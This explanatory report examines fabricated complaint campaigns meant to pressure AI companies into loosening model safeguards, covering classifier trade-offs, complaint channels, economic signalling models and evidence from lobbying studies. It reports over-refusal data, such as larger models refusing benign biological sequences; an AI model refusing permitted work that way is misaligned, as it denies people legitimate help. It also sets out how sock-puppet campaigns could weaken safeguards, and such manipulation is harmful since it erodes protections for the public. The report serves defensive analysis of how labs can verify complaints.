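# Fabricated complaint campaigns and AI safeguards: whether they work and how a lab can check complaints

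## Complaints about overcautious AI and what it means to fake them

Companies that offer AI models to the public limit what those models will do. A chatbot may decline to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, and the same caution may stop it from helping a student revise for a biology exam. Users complain about such refusals, and companies loosen or redesign their limits partly in response. Someone could exploit this with a fabricated complaint campaign, which is a coordinated rise in complaints with invented complainants, invented incidents or both. A company might mistake the campaign for real demand and weaken a protection it should keep, or become so suspicious of complaints that it dismisses honest users and leaves a faulty product unchanged.

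### Safeguards and their errors

A safeguard is anything that stops or limits a model's help with a risky request. Developers train models to refuse some requests, run automated filters alongside them, and reserve some abilities for people they have vetted. Many of the filters are safety classifiers, smaller systems that read requests or answers and flag those in a restricted area such as cyberattacks. After a flag, the company may refuse the request or use a fallback, which sends it to a less capable model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a fallback for one of Anthropic's models.

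A typical classifier gives each request a score *s* for how harmful it looks and blocks the request if the score reaches a threshold *τ*. A false positive is a harmless request that the safeguard blocks or weakens, and its rate is P(*s* ≥ *τ* | harmless). A false negative is a harmful request that the safeguard lets through, and its rate is P(*s* < *τ* | harmful). Lowering *τ* makes the filter stricter, so the false-positive rate rises or stays the same and the false-negative rate falls or stays the same.

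*Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) measures this trade-off on a detector for models that take images as well as text. Raising the threshold made the detector refuse fewer safe requests but let more unsafe ones through. Most categories of unsafe request stayed fairly easy to tell from safe ones across a range of settings, but one category overlapped with safe requests much more, and the choice of threshold mattered most there. An operator can change the threshold without retraining the model or the detector. It can therefore respond quickly when complaints about overcaution are right, but acting on unfounded complaints would quickly let more unsafe requests through.

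Even a good filter produces many aggrieved users. Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly 99% of the blocked requests are harmless. The people who sent the five harmful requests that got through have no reason to complain. A company can therefore learn a good deal about false positives from complaints, but almost nothing about false negatives.

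The trade-off holds for a given classifier, but a better one can reduce both errors at once. False refusals can also come from how a model is trained. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) split the model answers used in safety training into a refusal statement and a rationale for it, and found that the refusal statement itself contributed significantly to false refusals. A company that receives well-founded complaints can therefore sometimes fix the safeguard without weakening its protection.

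Many complaints are well founded. The problem is usually called over-refusal, which means that a model wrongly refuses often enough to be less useful for legitimate work. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested models on screening 200 biological sequences, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half benign. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37 of the 100 benign sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 with 18, whereas the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Because screening is a protective task, the larger models' refusals on the toxin stand-ins (57 for Sonnet and 71 for Opus) may also have been unhelpful. One test in one field doesn't show how often models over-refuse in ordinary use, but a biologist would have had grounds to complain about either of the two larger models.

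### How complaints reach a company

Some users complain through the product itself, by pressing a thumbs-down button under an answer, opening a support ticket, or filling in an appeal form. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests through a "Send feedback" option, and says that such reports help it "narrow and improve these safeguards". It has a separate form, *Cyber Use Case*, for people whose legitimate security work is blocked. Users can also appeal against bans, and organisations can ask for a review when Anthropic has paused their access. Complaints made in these ways are easier to check, because the sender usually has an account and the company may still hold a record of the request.

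Public complaints often lack that link. After Google tightened the filters of its Gemini app in August 2026, the app's Play Store rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars, according to The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026). This is a weak source, because it is an unsigned blog repeating another publisher's figures, and a star rating is little help in identifying which requests the filter blocked. Social media posts may at least include a screenshot. Journalists then pick up the more striking complaints. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that security researchers using Anthropic's coding tool had to restart whole sessions because something earlier in the conversation had triggered a block. Anthropic had warned that its new protections might flag some legitimate defensive work, and it gives a similar warning even to users it has approved for security work.

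Business customers pass on complaints from their own users, so a report may be second-hand by the time it reaches the company that runs the safeguard. In *We are unable to complete this request*, a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reported that a request to a Claude model had failed. Someone replied that Anthropic had blocked the request, and recalled a game developer who had apparently tripped the filter with words like "explode" and "destroy". Some large customers also have agreements under which the AI company does not store their requests, so it may have no record to check.

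Regulators are furthest removed from the original event. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, runs a database of reports called Consumer Sentinel. The reports come from consumers and, according to the FTC, also from police, industry, non-profit organisations and the Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles complaints about companies. The FTC's *2024 Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book* counts 6.5 million reports in that year and describes them as "unverified reports filed by consumers".

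About 200 of the reports in the FTC's database concern major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes these reports, which the news site FedScoop obtained through a public records request. Officials had removed the names, and FedScoop could not verify the claims. The FTC does not answer each complaint, but it uses them to decide where to direct its investigators, so an unchecked report can add to the pressure on a company.

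Few of the ChatGPT complaints that FedScoop published are about refusals. Most concern bills, usage limits, lost data or the removal of older models. One complainant did object in July 2025 to "Suppression of lawful expression", arguing that opaque safety rules may keep adults from legitimate topics. Others wanted tighter limits, especially on xAI's chatbot Grok, because of antisemitic output and a sexualised character that children could reach. Several had lost money to cryptocurrency frauds that falsely used xAI's name. Two complaints about the Chinese model DeepSeek have the same text, except that one ends by demanding an immediate investigation. One person may have filed twice, or two people may have used the same text, but an outside reader cannot tell because the names were removed.

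### Is the complainant real, and is the complaint true?

People may call a complaint fake because the complainant is not a real person acting independently, or because the refusal did not happen as described or was correct. Either can be true without the other, and they need different checks. A company can find out whether complainants exist through a contact audit, which means writing to a sample of the named complainants to ask whether they sent the complaint. It can find out whether a refusal occurs by replaying the request, which means running it again on the same version of the model. Whether the refusal was wrong is a matter of judgement about what the safeguard ought to cover.

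Research on online manipulation makes a similar distinction. Astroturfing means making an organised campaign look like the independent views of many ordinary people. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) points out that the opinion in such a campaign need not be false, because the deception is about who is expressing it and whether they are acting independently. For example, OpenAI attributed a covert campaign against American data centres to operators linked to China, and TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* noted in its headline that they "used facts that happen to be true". Other accounts invented the harm as well. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) records apparently fake users on X falsely claiming that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data.

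| | The fault is real | The fault is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **The complainant is a real, independent person** | A biologist meets a wrongful refusal and asks a chatbot to write the complaint. | A user reaches an ordinary usage limit and reports it as a safety block. |
| **The complainant is invented or under someone else's control** | A false identity describes a wrongful refusal that anyone can reproduce. Outside the field of refusals, the data-centre campaign that TechSpot covered comes close. | A false identity describes a refusal that never took place. The closest known parallel is the set of X accounts that OpenAI caught inventing a data breach. |

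Many people use AI to help write complaints, as the biologist in the table would. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They estimated that AI had written or substantially modified 17.7% of the text by August 2024. Before chatbots were widely used, their method wrongly flagged 1.5%. The share was slightly higher in areas with less formal education, which suggests that people may use AI because they find official prose difficult. One complaint in the FTC file begins "Here's a version tailored for the FTC complaint", evidently left over from a chatbot's reply.

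How much such a trace should count against a complaint depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that AI writes every fabricated complaint and 18% of honest ones. AI authorship then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.18, or about 5.6, for the claim that a complaint is fabricated. If one complaint in 100 is fabricated, AI authorship raises the odds from 1:99 to 5.6:99, a probability of about 5%, so about 19 in 20 AI-written complaints would still come from honest people. The 18% estimate is now more than two years old. Staff also can't rely on recognizing AI writing. When Dawkins and her colleagues asked people to distinguish human posts from the output of a model tuned on real tweets, participants were right 54% of the time.

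Sincere complaints can also be mistaken. One Claude user told the FTC that the notice "Out of messages until 6:00" suggested discrimination or a regional filter, though an ordinary usage limit would produce the same notice. Other complainants relied on what the chatbot had said about itself. One wrote that three versions of ChatGPT had "independently confirmed the theft" of their ideas. A model can fluently confess to something that never happened, and it can just as easily give a wrong explanation of why it refused a request. Confirming that a complainant exists therefore doesn't show whether the complaint is correct.

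### Kinds of complaint wave

A complaint wave is a sharp rise in complaints on one subject, whatever the cause. It may be spontaneous, as when an update breaks something for thousands of people in the same week. It may also come from real users who have agreed to complain together, which is ordinary consumer politics, not fraud. In a scripted campaign, the senders submit the same text with small changes, and a lab can't tell from the text alone how many people are behind it. If the complainants are invented, the campaign uses sock puppets, which are false identities run by someone pretending to be a separate person.

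The FTC file contains a small scripted campaign. Five complaints about OpenAI's removal of its GPT-4o model in August 2025 share a body of text, and four of them carry the heading "Cross-Border Consumer Protection Demand". The senders gave different personal details. One claimed to have 378 prompts to rewrite, requiring 250 hours of work, while another claimed about 300 prompts and 90 hours. One left the placeholder "(Country)" unfilled. Another, supposedly from Singapore, reported using the service since 29 February 2025, a date that does not exist.

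Those slips are good evidence of a shared template but poor evidence that the complaints were invented, because real users filling in a form carelessly would make them too. The grievance was also based on fact, since OpenAI had withdrawn the model and then restored it only for paying users. The senders wanted the model back and were not asking for weaker safeguards. Still, the example shows that without names and account records, a reader can tell little from the wording about whether complaints are real.

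Several parties might gain from inventing complaints about refusals. Criminals would like help that safeguards now deny them. So would people who copy models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Some classifiers exist specifically to block distillation, and The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had tied more than 15,000 accounts to one distillation effort. A rival company might want to damage a competitor's reputation, and a hostile state might want that too, or access to the restricted abilities. A business that resells a model might want fewer interruptions for its customers. But motive is weak evidence of fabrication, because many honest complainants also want looser limits.

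As of December 2026, there is no public case of a fabricated complaint campaign that loosened an AI lab's safeguards. This is only a weak reason to doubt that such campaigns are common, because support tickets and appeals are private, companies rarely disclose which complaints persuaded them, and a successful campaign would look from outside like a company listening to its customers.

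## Theory: what a decision-maker can learn from the number of complaints

When complaints about a safeguard surge, the company has to decide how much to change its view of the safeguard. That depends on the surge's likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the surge would be if the safeguard were faulty than if it worked well. A campaign of invented complaints lowers that ratio. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem for decades, with lobbyists and protesters instead of users.

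### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company thinks there is a 30% chance that one of its safeguards is too strict. If it is, a genuine wave of complaints appears with probability 0.6. If it isn't, some users will still be annoyed, and a genuine wave appears with probability 0.2. A wave then arrives, and for now the company can assume it is genuine.

- Badly tuned, with a wave: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
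- Well tuned, with a wave: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14
- Chance that the safeguard is badly tuned: 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14) = 56%

The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3.

Suppose there is also a 30% chance that someone fabricates a wave of complaints, whatever the state of the safeguard and whether or not real users are complaining. The company can't tell a fabricated wave from a real one, and it sees no wave only if neither occurs.

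- Probability of a wave if badly tuned: 1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72
- Probability of a wave if well tuned: 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44
- Chance that the safeguard is badly tuned: (0.3 × 0.72) / (0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.44) = 0.216 / 0.524 = 41%

The ratio has fallen to 0.72 / 0.44, or 1.64. Finally, suppose the company can run a check, such as a contact audit, that rejects 80% of purely fabricated waves and wrongly rejects 5% of waves that contain a genuine one. The probability of a purely fabricated wave is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 if the safeguard is badly tuned and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 if it is well tuned.

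- Probability of a wave that passes if badly tuned: (0.95 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.12) = 0.594
- Probability of a wave that passes if well tuned: (0.95 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.24) = 0.238
- Chance that the safeguard is badly tuned: (0.3 × 0.594) / (0.3 × 0.594 + 0.7 × 0.238) = 0.178 / 0.345 = 52%

The ratio rises back to 2.5, so even an imperfect check recovers most of the lost information. If a wave of complaints fails the check, the chance that the safeguard is flawed falls to 21%, which is still far from proof that it is sound.

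The company's next step depends on how sure it must be of a fault before it loosens a safeguard. The table compares a company that acts when the chance of a fault reaches 40% with one that waits until it reaches 50%.

| | Acts at 40%: loosens a badly tuned safeguard | Acts at 40%: loosens a sound one | Acts at 50%: loosens a badly tuned safeguard | Acts at 50%: loosens a sound one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
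| No fabrication | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Fabrication, no check | 72% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Fabrication, with the check | 59% | 24% | 59% | 24% |

Without a check, fabrication more than doubles the mistakes of the company with the lower bar. The stricter company makes no such mistakes, but only because it now ignores every wave of complaints, including genuine ones. The check returns both companies nearly to their original positions.

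The 30% chance of fabrication is the least certain number, because there is no known case to base it on. If the chance were 5%, an unchecked wave of complaints would still raise the chance of a fault to 53%, and the company would lose little by trusting complaints without verifying them.

### Free complaints and costly ones

The example assumes that genuine waves of complaints are more common when a safeguard is faulty. That may not be true if complaining takes no effort and carries no penalty, and users want looser limits than the company does. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses messages of this kind, which economists call cheap talk. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver needs in order to choose well. When their preferences differ, the sender reveals only a broad range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the message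 is more informative the closer their preferences are.

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Astroturf*, use a simpler version in which an interest group lobbies a public official. It also applies to safeguards. Suppose the right strictness is either 1 or 2, with equal probability. The company wants to match it but doesn't know which it is. A group of users knows the right strictness and always wants a setting one unit looser. The group's loss is the square of the distance between the setting it wants and the one it gets.

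The company leaves the setting at 2 if the group stays silent and lowers it to 1 if the group complains and is believed. If the right setting is 2, the group wants 1, so a complaint that is believed reduces its loss from 1 to 0, a gain of 1 unit. If the right setting is 1, the group wants 0, so the complaint reduces its loss from 4 to 1, a gain of 3 units.

When complaining takes no effort, the group complains whether or not the safeguard is too strict, so the company learns nothing and does best with the middle setting, 1.5. If a complaint takes between 1 and 3 units of effort, the group complains only when the safeguard is too strict, so the company can believe the complaint. If it takes more than 3 units, the group won't complain even when the safeguard is too strict, so a very burdensome appeal form would also leave the company uninformed.

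Political scientists have applied this reasoning to outside lobbying, in which an interest group asks the public to press officials on its behalf. For *Outside Lobbying*, Kollman (1998) interviewed more than ninety group leaders and policymakers in Washington and compared their accounts with opinion polls. He found that leaders mostly appealed to the public when their position already had wide support, and seldom just to create the appearance of it, though there were important exceptions. This pattern would be expected if indifferent people are hard to mobilise. However, the evidence is from the 1990s, when a letter to Congress took someone's time to write.

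The effort of complaining doesn't screen out everyone with a motive to mislead. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) describes a leader who learns from the size of a protest, but some extremists protest regardless of what they know, to sway the decision. A person who badly wants help that a safeguard blocks is in the same position, and will fill in a long form to get it.

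### A hidden sponsor

Lyon and Maxwell mainly consider a firm that gains from a looser rule whatever the facts. Everyone knows this, so the decision-maker learns nothing from the firm's own pleas. But the firm can secretly pay a sympathetic group to speak up when it would otherwise keep quiet. In the safeguard example, an unpaid group keeps quiet when the right setting is 2, because complaining is then not worthwhile for it.

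Once the company realises this happens, it can no longer tell from a complaint which setting is right, so it goes back to 1.5. The sponsor gets half the loosening it wanted. Users whose safeguard should be at 1 also get 1.5, so they lose half the correction they were due. The sponsor doesn't have to cover the full cost of the complaint, because the group likes the result too. If the company never investigates, covering 0.75 units is enough.

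Lyon and Maxwell then let the official audit a share of the messages, and assume that an audit always exposes a hidden payment. To deter the sponsor, the official must audit a larger share when the sponsor stands to gain more or when false complaints are cheaper. As the price of a false complaint approaches zero, the official must audit almost every message, and may do better to tolerate some deception. Lyon and Maxwell argue that requiring disclosure of such payments would help. But someone running false identities is unlikely to comply. In their model, an exposed sponsor loses only the campaign. A company that can also ban accounts or sue could deter the same sponsor with fewer audits.

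The lobbyists Lyon and Maxwell describe are real people who have to be paid. Invented complainants cost only what it takes to create the accounts and write the text, so the falling price is a more serious problem for an AI company than for the officials Lyon and Maxwell had in mind.

### What a large number adds

Even ten thousand complaints can contain little information. *Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) shows that if each person's own evidence is too imprecise, a petition can't pool it, however many informed people there are. A user who has seen one odd refusal is in roughly that position, because one refusal is weak evidence of the safeguard's overall error rate.

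In laboratory and online experiments by Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, sharing information within groups led the policymaker to make better choices. But users who compare refusals on a forum before complaining will also tend to send similar complaints at about the same time, which can make honest complaints look coordinated.

Ekmekci and Lauermann (2019), in *Information Aggregation in Large Protests*, add people who take part regardless of what they know, such as paid protesters. The policymaker sees only the total turnout. Its informativeness is

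*p* = (expected turnout if change is needed − expected turnout if it is not) / *σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the number of people who would have come anyway. If a faulty safeguard draws 300 more complaints than a sound one, and the irrelevant complaints vary with a standard deviation of 100, then *p* is 3. If the standard deviation rises to 300, *p* falls to 1. It is the unpredictability of the fakes that does the damage, since a company could simply subtract a number it knew in advance.

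Noise also does harm indirectly, because honest people have less reason to take part when they expect the policymaker to disregard turnout. The gap in the numerator then shrinks as well. In the version of the model that Ekmekci and Lauermann solve most fully, a small increase in noise past a certain point ends informative participation altogether. Participation in real complaint channels would probably decline more gradually, because people in the model weigh their chance of changing the outcome, whereas many users press thumbs-down because they are annoyed.

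The same paper qualifies the case for making it harder to complain. If the participants' evidence is good and their interests are close to the policymaker's, participation without barriers gives the most information possible. Barriers help when evidence is weak and interests diverge. A one-click report may therefore work well for an ordinary mistake, such as a blocked recipe, but badly for a safeguard that some users have strong reasons to want removed.

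### Cheap text and the cost of suspicion

Language models make it possible to write a detailed, individual-sounding complaint with almost no effort. The best evidence on the effects of this change comes from job applications, where employers used to treat a carefully tailored letter as a sign of effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models were widely used, tailoring an application better by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the asking price by $26, on bids of $30 to $250. Afterwards, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

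The number of complaints should lose value in the same way. If easily produced text raised the chance of a fabricated wave in the worked example from 30% to 60%, an unchecked wave would raise the company's estimate only from 30% to 35%. The parallel is imperfect because job applicants are real people whose applications came to take less effort. A fabricated campaign also needs accounts, which a company can still make expensive to obtain.

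Employers came to doubt honest applicants too. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined more than five million applications on the same site around the launch of its AI writing tool. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%, and it fell for letters written both with and without the tool. Employers gave more weight to workers' reputation scores, which may favour established workers over newcomers. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which applications reveal nothing about ability, and found that the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

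A company that grows suspicious of complaints may likewise listen mainly to customers it already knows. A student or independent researcher with a new account and a real grievance would then get less attention, even though safeguards may misjudge such people most.

Some campaigns might aim for this. Denter and Ginzburg (2024), in *Troll Farms*, model a sender who mixes uninformative messages with genuine ones that look the same. The fakes pull the audience back towards its initial belief, and the sender can use them to discredit true messages it dislikes. A rival who wanted an AI product to stay irritating could flood the company with fake complaints about a real fault. Denter and Ginzburg also prove that fakes are more useful to the sender when genuine messages are more reliable. In the worked example, if sound safeguards drew genuine waves with probability 0.1 instead of 0.2, an unchecked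 wave would raise the chance of a fault to 45% instead of 41%, because the more reliable genuine complaints would make each fake more credible. Making genuine complaints more reliable therefore doesn't remove the need to check where complaints come from.

*Exploiting Information Power*, a draft textbook chapter on lobbying, lists other things besides effort that can make a message believable: facts the receiver can verify, sources with a reputation to protect, and advice that goes against the adviser's known leanings. If a biosecurity specialist who usually argues for tighter limits reports that a filter is blocking vaccine research, that report deserves more attention than a thousand anonymous posts. So does a complaint that includes a request the company can replay.

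### Pressure without belief

In all these models, the decision-maker changes course only if its beliefs about the facts change. Lyon and Maxwell contrast this with an older tradition in economics that treats influence simply as pressure, and cite work on activists who threaten firms with boycotts. A company that puts the chance of a fault at 30% might believe none of the new complaints and still loosen the safeguard, because it expects the bad publicity to hurt it more than loosening the safeguard would. A fall in an app's star rating puts off new customers whether or not the reviews are honest. Employees who spend weeks reading hostile posts about their work may want the argument to end, and some may quit.

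The models also assume that the decision-maker wants only to get the setting right. An AI company earns money from its users, so it may already have a commercial reason to refuse fewer requests and to accept weak evidence for doing so.

Invented customers have no subscriptions to cancel, so a fabricated campaign can cost a company revenue only by changing what real customers or business partners do, usually through the press or social media. Elected officials face similar pressure, since letters from constituents are also a warning about votes, and this limits how far field experiments on legislators apply to companies.

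## Studies of how mass messages affect officials

Two field experiments have tested whether messages from constituents change legislators' votes, and both found that a small number of messages had a large effect. Statistical studies of regulators, who may receive hundreds of thousands of comments on one rule, have mostly found little or no effect. The senders in the legislative experiments, and most of those who wrote to the regulators, were real people, so this research is better evidence about organised complaints than about fabricated ones.

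### Messages to legislators

Daniel Bergan, who studies advocacy campaigns at Michigan State University, ran the first experiment with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. According to *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee, 2020), a review written for campaigners, Bergan randomly divided 120 state legislators into two groups. Email software directed the coalition's supporters to email only one group. In *Ask the expert* (2023), Bergan says that the emails raised support in critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points.

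*Writing Your Representatives*, an independent review of the evidence posted on an online forum, reports that the legislators received only about three emails each. Even so few emails might influence a New Hampshire legislator, who represents only about 3,000 people and may hear from very few of them about a given bill.

The estimate is imprecise. If each group had 60 members and about half would have supported the bill anyway, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 18 points in either direction. Researchers can narrow that range by adjusting for past votes, but an experiment of this size can't distinguish a modest effect from a very large one.

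Bergan and his colleague Richard Cole ran the second experiment in Michigan in 2011, on a bill requiring schools to have an anti-bullying policy. They randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 calls, or none. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill, asked whether they would urge their legislator to support it, and connected those who agreed to the legislator's office (Bergan 2015). Legislators assigned any calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none.

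Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22, though there were too few legislators in each group to rule out a difference. Bergan plausibly suggests that a handful of calls may be enough because state legislators seldom hear from the public about an obscure bill. If the same is true of an AI company, the first few complaints about a little-known filter could matter more than the next thousand. A fabricated campaign might then succeed while still too small to look suspicious.

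The Michigan callers were real constituents who supported the bill, although most probably wouldn't have called if the firm hadn't phoned them first. Legislators might react the same way to invented callers if they couldn't tell them from real ones, but neither experiment tested that. Bergan also expects smaller effects on issues that, unlike the anti-bullying bill, get more publicity or divide the parties.

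A shift in votes doesn't often change the result, because most votes aren't close. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that it would take about 17,000 messages to change one outcome in the Michigan legislature, with a plausible range of 6,200 to 130,000. That figure depends heavily on the author's assumptions and on evidence the author describes as weak.

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment, and the forum review includes no others of the kind. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) is the nearest later work. It reports four experiments with three professional lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbying had no detectable effect on legislators' positions, which is a reason not to assume that contact with a decision-maker always has an effect. This doesn't contradict Bergan's results, because the lobbyists offered expertise, not evidence of what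 voters wanted, and met each legislator only once or twice.

Officials also tend to give constituents less credit when they disagree with them. Bergan describes surveys in which state and local policymakers read a hypothetical letter and rated its writer as less knowledgeable if they disagreed with it. In a later study, he and two colleagues showed local officials an email about raising the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the email rated its writer lower on understanding, sincerity and strength of conviction, and thought the writer less representative of the community. They were also more likely to suspect that it was a form letter. Officials gave the writer more credit for understanding the issue when the email summarised and cited a study.

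These were ratings of imaginary people, not decisions. Still, staff who already think a safeguard is too strict may believe complaints about it too readily, and those who helped design it may be too reluctant to believe them. A citation is also weak evidence that a complainant is honest, because a language model can now supply one with no effort.

### Replies to letters written by AI

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested whether legislators' offices would treat AI-written letters as credible. They summarise the experiment in *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In 2020 they asked students to write left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote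 new letters using these as examples. The researchers sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, some written by students and some by the model, and compared the reply rates.

Legislators replied to the AI-written letters only about two percentage points less often than to human-written ones. The reply rates were almost identical for gun control and health care. For education, the AI-written letters had a slightly higher reply rate, though the difference could have been chance. For the other three issues, their reply rate was about four points lower.

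Magee puts the two-point gap in context with an experiment in which legislators in 44 states received requests for help registering to vote. They answered 60.5% of those signed Jake Mueller and 55.3% of those signed DeShawn Jackson. The sender's apparent race therefore made more difference than AI authorship did, although the two experiments used different kinds of message.

Kreps and Kriner measured reply rates because a busy office is unlikely to answer an email that is obviously automated. A reply is therefore reasonable evidence that the letter passed as a constituent's, but not that it changed the legislator's mind, since an assistant can send a standard answer to a letter the legislator never reads. In another experiment in Magee's review, researchers sent all 100 US senators letters from constituents for and against immigration. Fifty-six senators answered both sides. They were nearly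 twice as likely to mention their pro-immigration record to a supporter of immigration as to an opponent. The letters affected what senators said about their record, not the record itself. Likewise, a sympathetic reply from an AI company's support desk doesn't mean that anyone has adjusted a filter.

The comparison is also limited because students wrote the human letters on request, so neither set came from constituents with a concern of their own. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could imitate a student's advocacy letter, but it does not show that legislators find invented constituents as convincing as real ones.

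GPT-3 also made mistakes that gave it away. One letter came from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father. Kreps and Kriner advised offices to watch for letters without details about the district. Current models make far fewer such mistakes and can easily add local detail, so the gap would probably be smaller today. *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication* (Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich, 2025) examines how people's attitudes and behaviour change once they know that AI may have written a message. If officials react as employers did to tailored job applications, they will also pay less attention to honest writers.

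### Comments on proposed regulations

US federal agencies usually publish a draft rule and invite comments before adopting a final version. Advocacy groups often respond with mass comment campaigns, in which supporters submit the same letter, sometimes with a few words of their own. Most of these campaigns have an openly named sponsor, unlike the many fabricated comments submitted to a government consultation on net neutrality in 2017.

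Balla, Beck and colleagues, in *Lost in the Flood*, examined 1,049 such campaigns on 22 rules of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), all proposed and completed between 2012 and January 2017. They compared the campaigns with 417 comments that companies and other organisations had submitted in their own names, which tended to be longer and more technical. They also compared each draft rule with the final version, recording, for example, whether the final version covered more companies, set tougher limits or allowed more time to comply. This let them calculate how many of a comment's requests matched what the EPA did.

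In its published responses, the EPA referred to 81% of the campaigns and 79% of the organisations' own comments, but it mentioned the average campaign only three times and the average organisation's comment 14 times. The final rules matched 26% of the campaigns' requests and 42% of the organisations'.

The difference may have more to do with who was asking than with the form letters. Companies facing regulation wrote most of the technical comments, while environmental groups and their allies ran most of the campaigns. When Balla and colleagues controlled for this, the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. Campaigns by regulated industries also did better (39%) than those by environmental groups (16%), even though the Obama administration was closer to the environmental groups.

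Larger campaigns did no better than smaller ones. The correlation between the number of letters in a campaign and how closely the final rule matched its requests was 0.01. Half the campaigns had 285 letters or fewer, but a few enormous ones raised the average to 8,083. Balla and colleagues do not claim to have measured cause and effect. The EPA may also have anticipated some campaigns and adjusted its drafts beforehand, which this method would miss.

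Judge-Lord (2021), in *Public Pressure Campaigns and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, objects to comparing form letters with technical comments because one organisation often sends both. For example, the Sierra Club's lawyers write a long submission while its digital team collects signatures for a short one. To find out whether the signatures help, researchers should compare lobbying efforts with and without mass campaigns.

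In the chapter *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord compares 31 rules that attracted mass campaigns with 45 that did not, drawn from many agencies. Coders grouped organisations into coalitions and scored each from −2 to 2 by how far the final rule had moved towards what the coalition wanted. Coalitions representing private interests scored 0.45 higher when they ran a campaign, but the standard error was 0.34, so the true effect could be zero. Public-interest coalitions scored about one point lower when they ran one.

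Public-interest groups probably run campaigns when they expect a hard fight, or to attract members and donations. Public support itself is unlikely to make agencies less sympathetic. Two cases from the chapter suggest that the number of letters may be a poor guide to the outcome. Fifteen environmental organisations gathered about 944,000 comments on a rule about which waters federal law protects, while a small coalition led by the legal group Earthjustice gathered none on a rule about air pollution. Both received the same score, for getting some of what they wanted.

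### Influence through politicians

Mass comments could still affect an agency indirectly, by changing what politicians do. Judge-Lord interviewed officials about the FTC's "Do Not Call" rule, which restricted telemarketing. The officials had expected Congress to side with the industry, which had donated to many members' campaigns. But thousands of people wrote in support of the rule, and officials said this "scared off" the politicians the industry was relying on. The following year, Congress passed a law supporting the rule.

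The statistics offer less support for this route. Rules with more mass comments did attract more comments from members of Congress, but a controversial rule would attract both anyway. The chapter's abstract says that coalitions did better when they had more legislators on their side, but in the chapter's regression each extra legislator was associated with a negligible increase of 0.008 points on the five-point scale. The dissertation's *Conclusion* still describes Congress as the most likely route. The "Do Not Call" case is some evidence that this route exists, but it doesn't show that the route is common.

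Politicians and officials can also use comments to defend a decision they already favour. Rachel Potter calls this political cover in *More than spam* (2017), another Brookings study. She examined 359 rules that the EPA proposed between 2007 and 2014, and found that 57 had attracted at least one mass campaign. Potter says nobody can tell from such data whether campaigns changed the rules, because nobody knows what the EPA would otherwise have done. But she did find that officials cited comment totals. In 2011 an EPA official defended a clean air rule before a hostile congressional committee by pointing to 800,000 supportive comments, about two-thirds of them from organised campaigns.

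Opponents of regulation used the same argument. When President Trump ordered a review of the protected-waters rule, he cited opposition from farmers and ranchers, and Potter suggests that he may have been thinking of 47 campaigns against it. A manager at an AI company who already wants to loosen a safeguard could similarly cite the number of complaints, even if the complaints were fabricated.

### Effects on onlookers

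Complaints provide cover only if other people believe them. In *The Disconcerting Potential of Online Disinformation*, Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2021) showed pro-Russian astroturfing comments to 2,353 people to test whether fake comments persuade readers. The comments changed some readers' opinions and made readers less certain of their views. The researchers warned some participants in advance, but only warnings that rebutted the specific arguments helped, and their effect didn't last.

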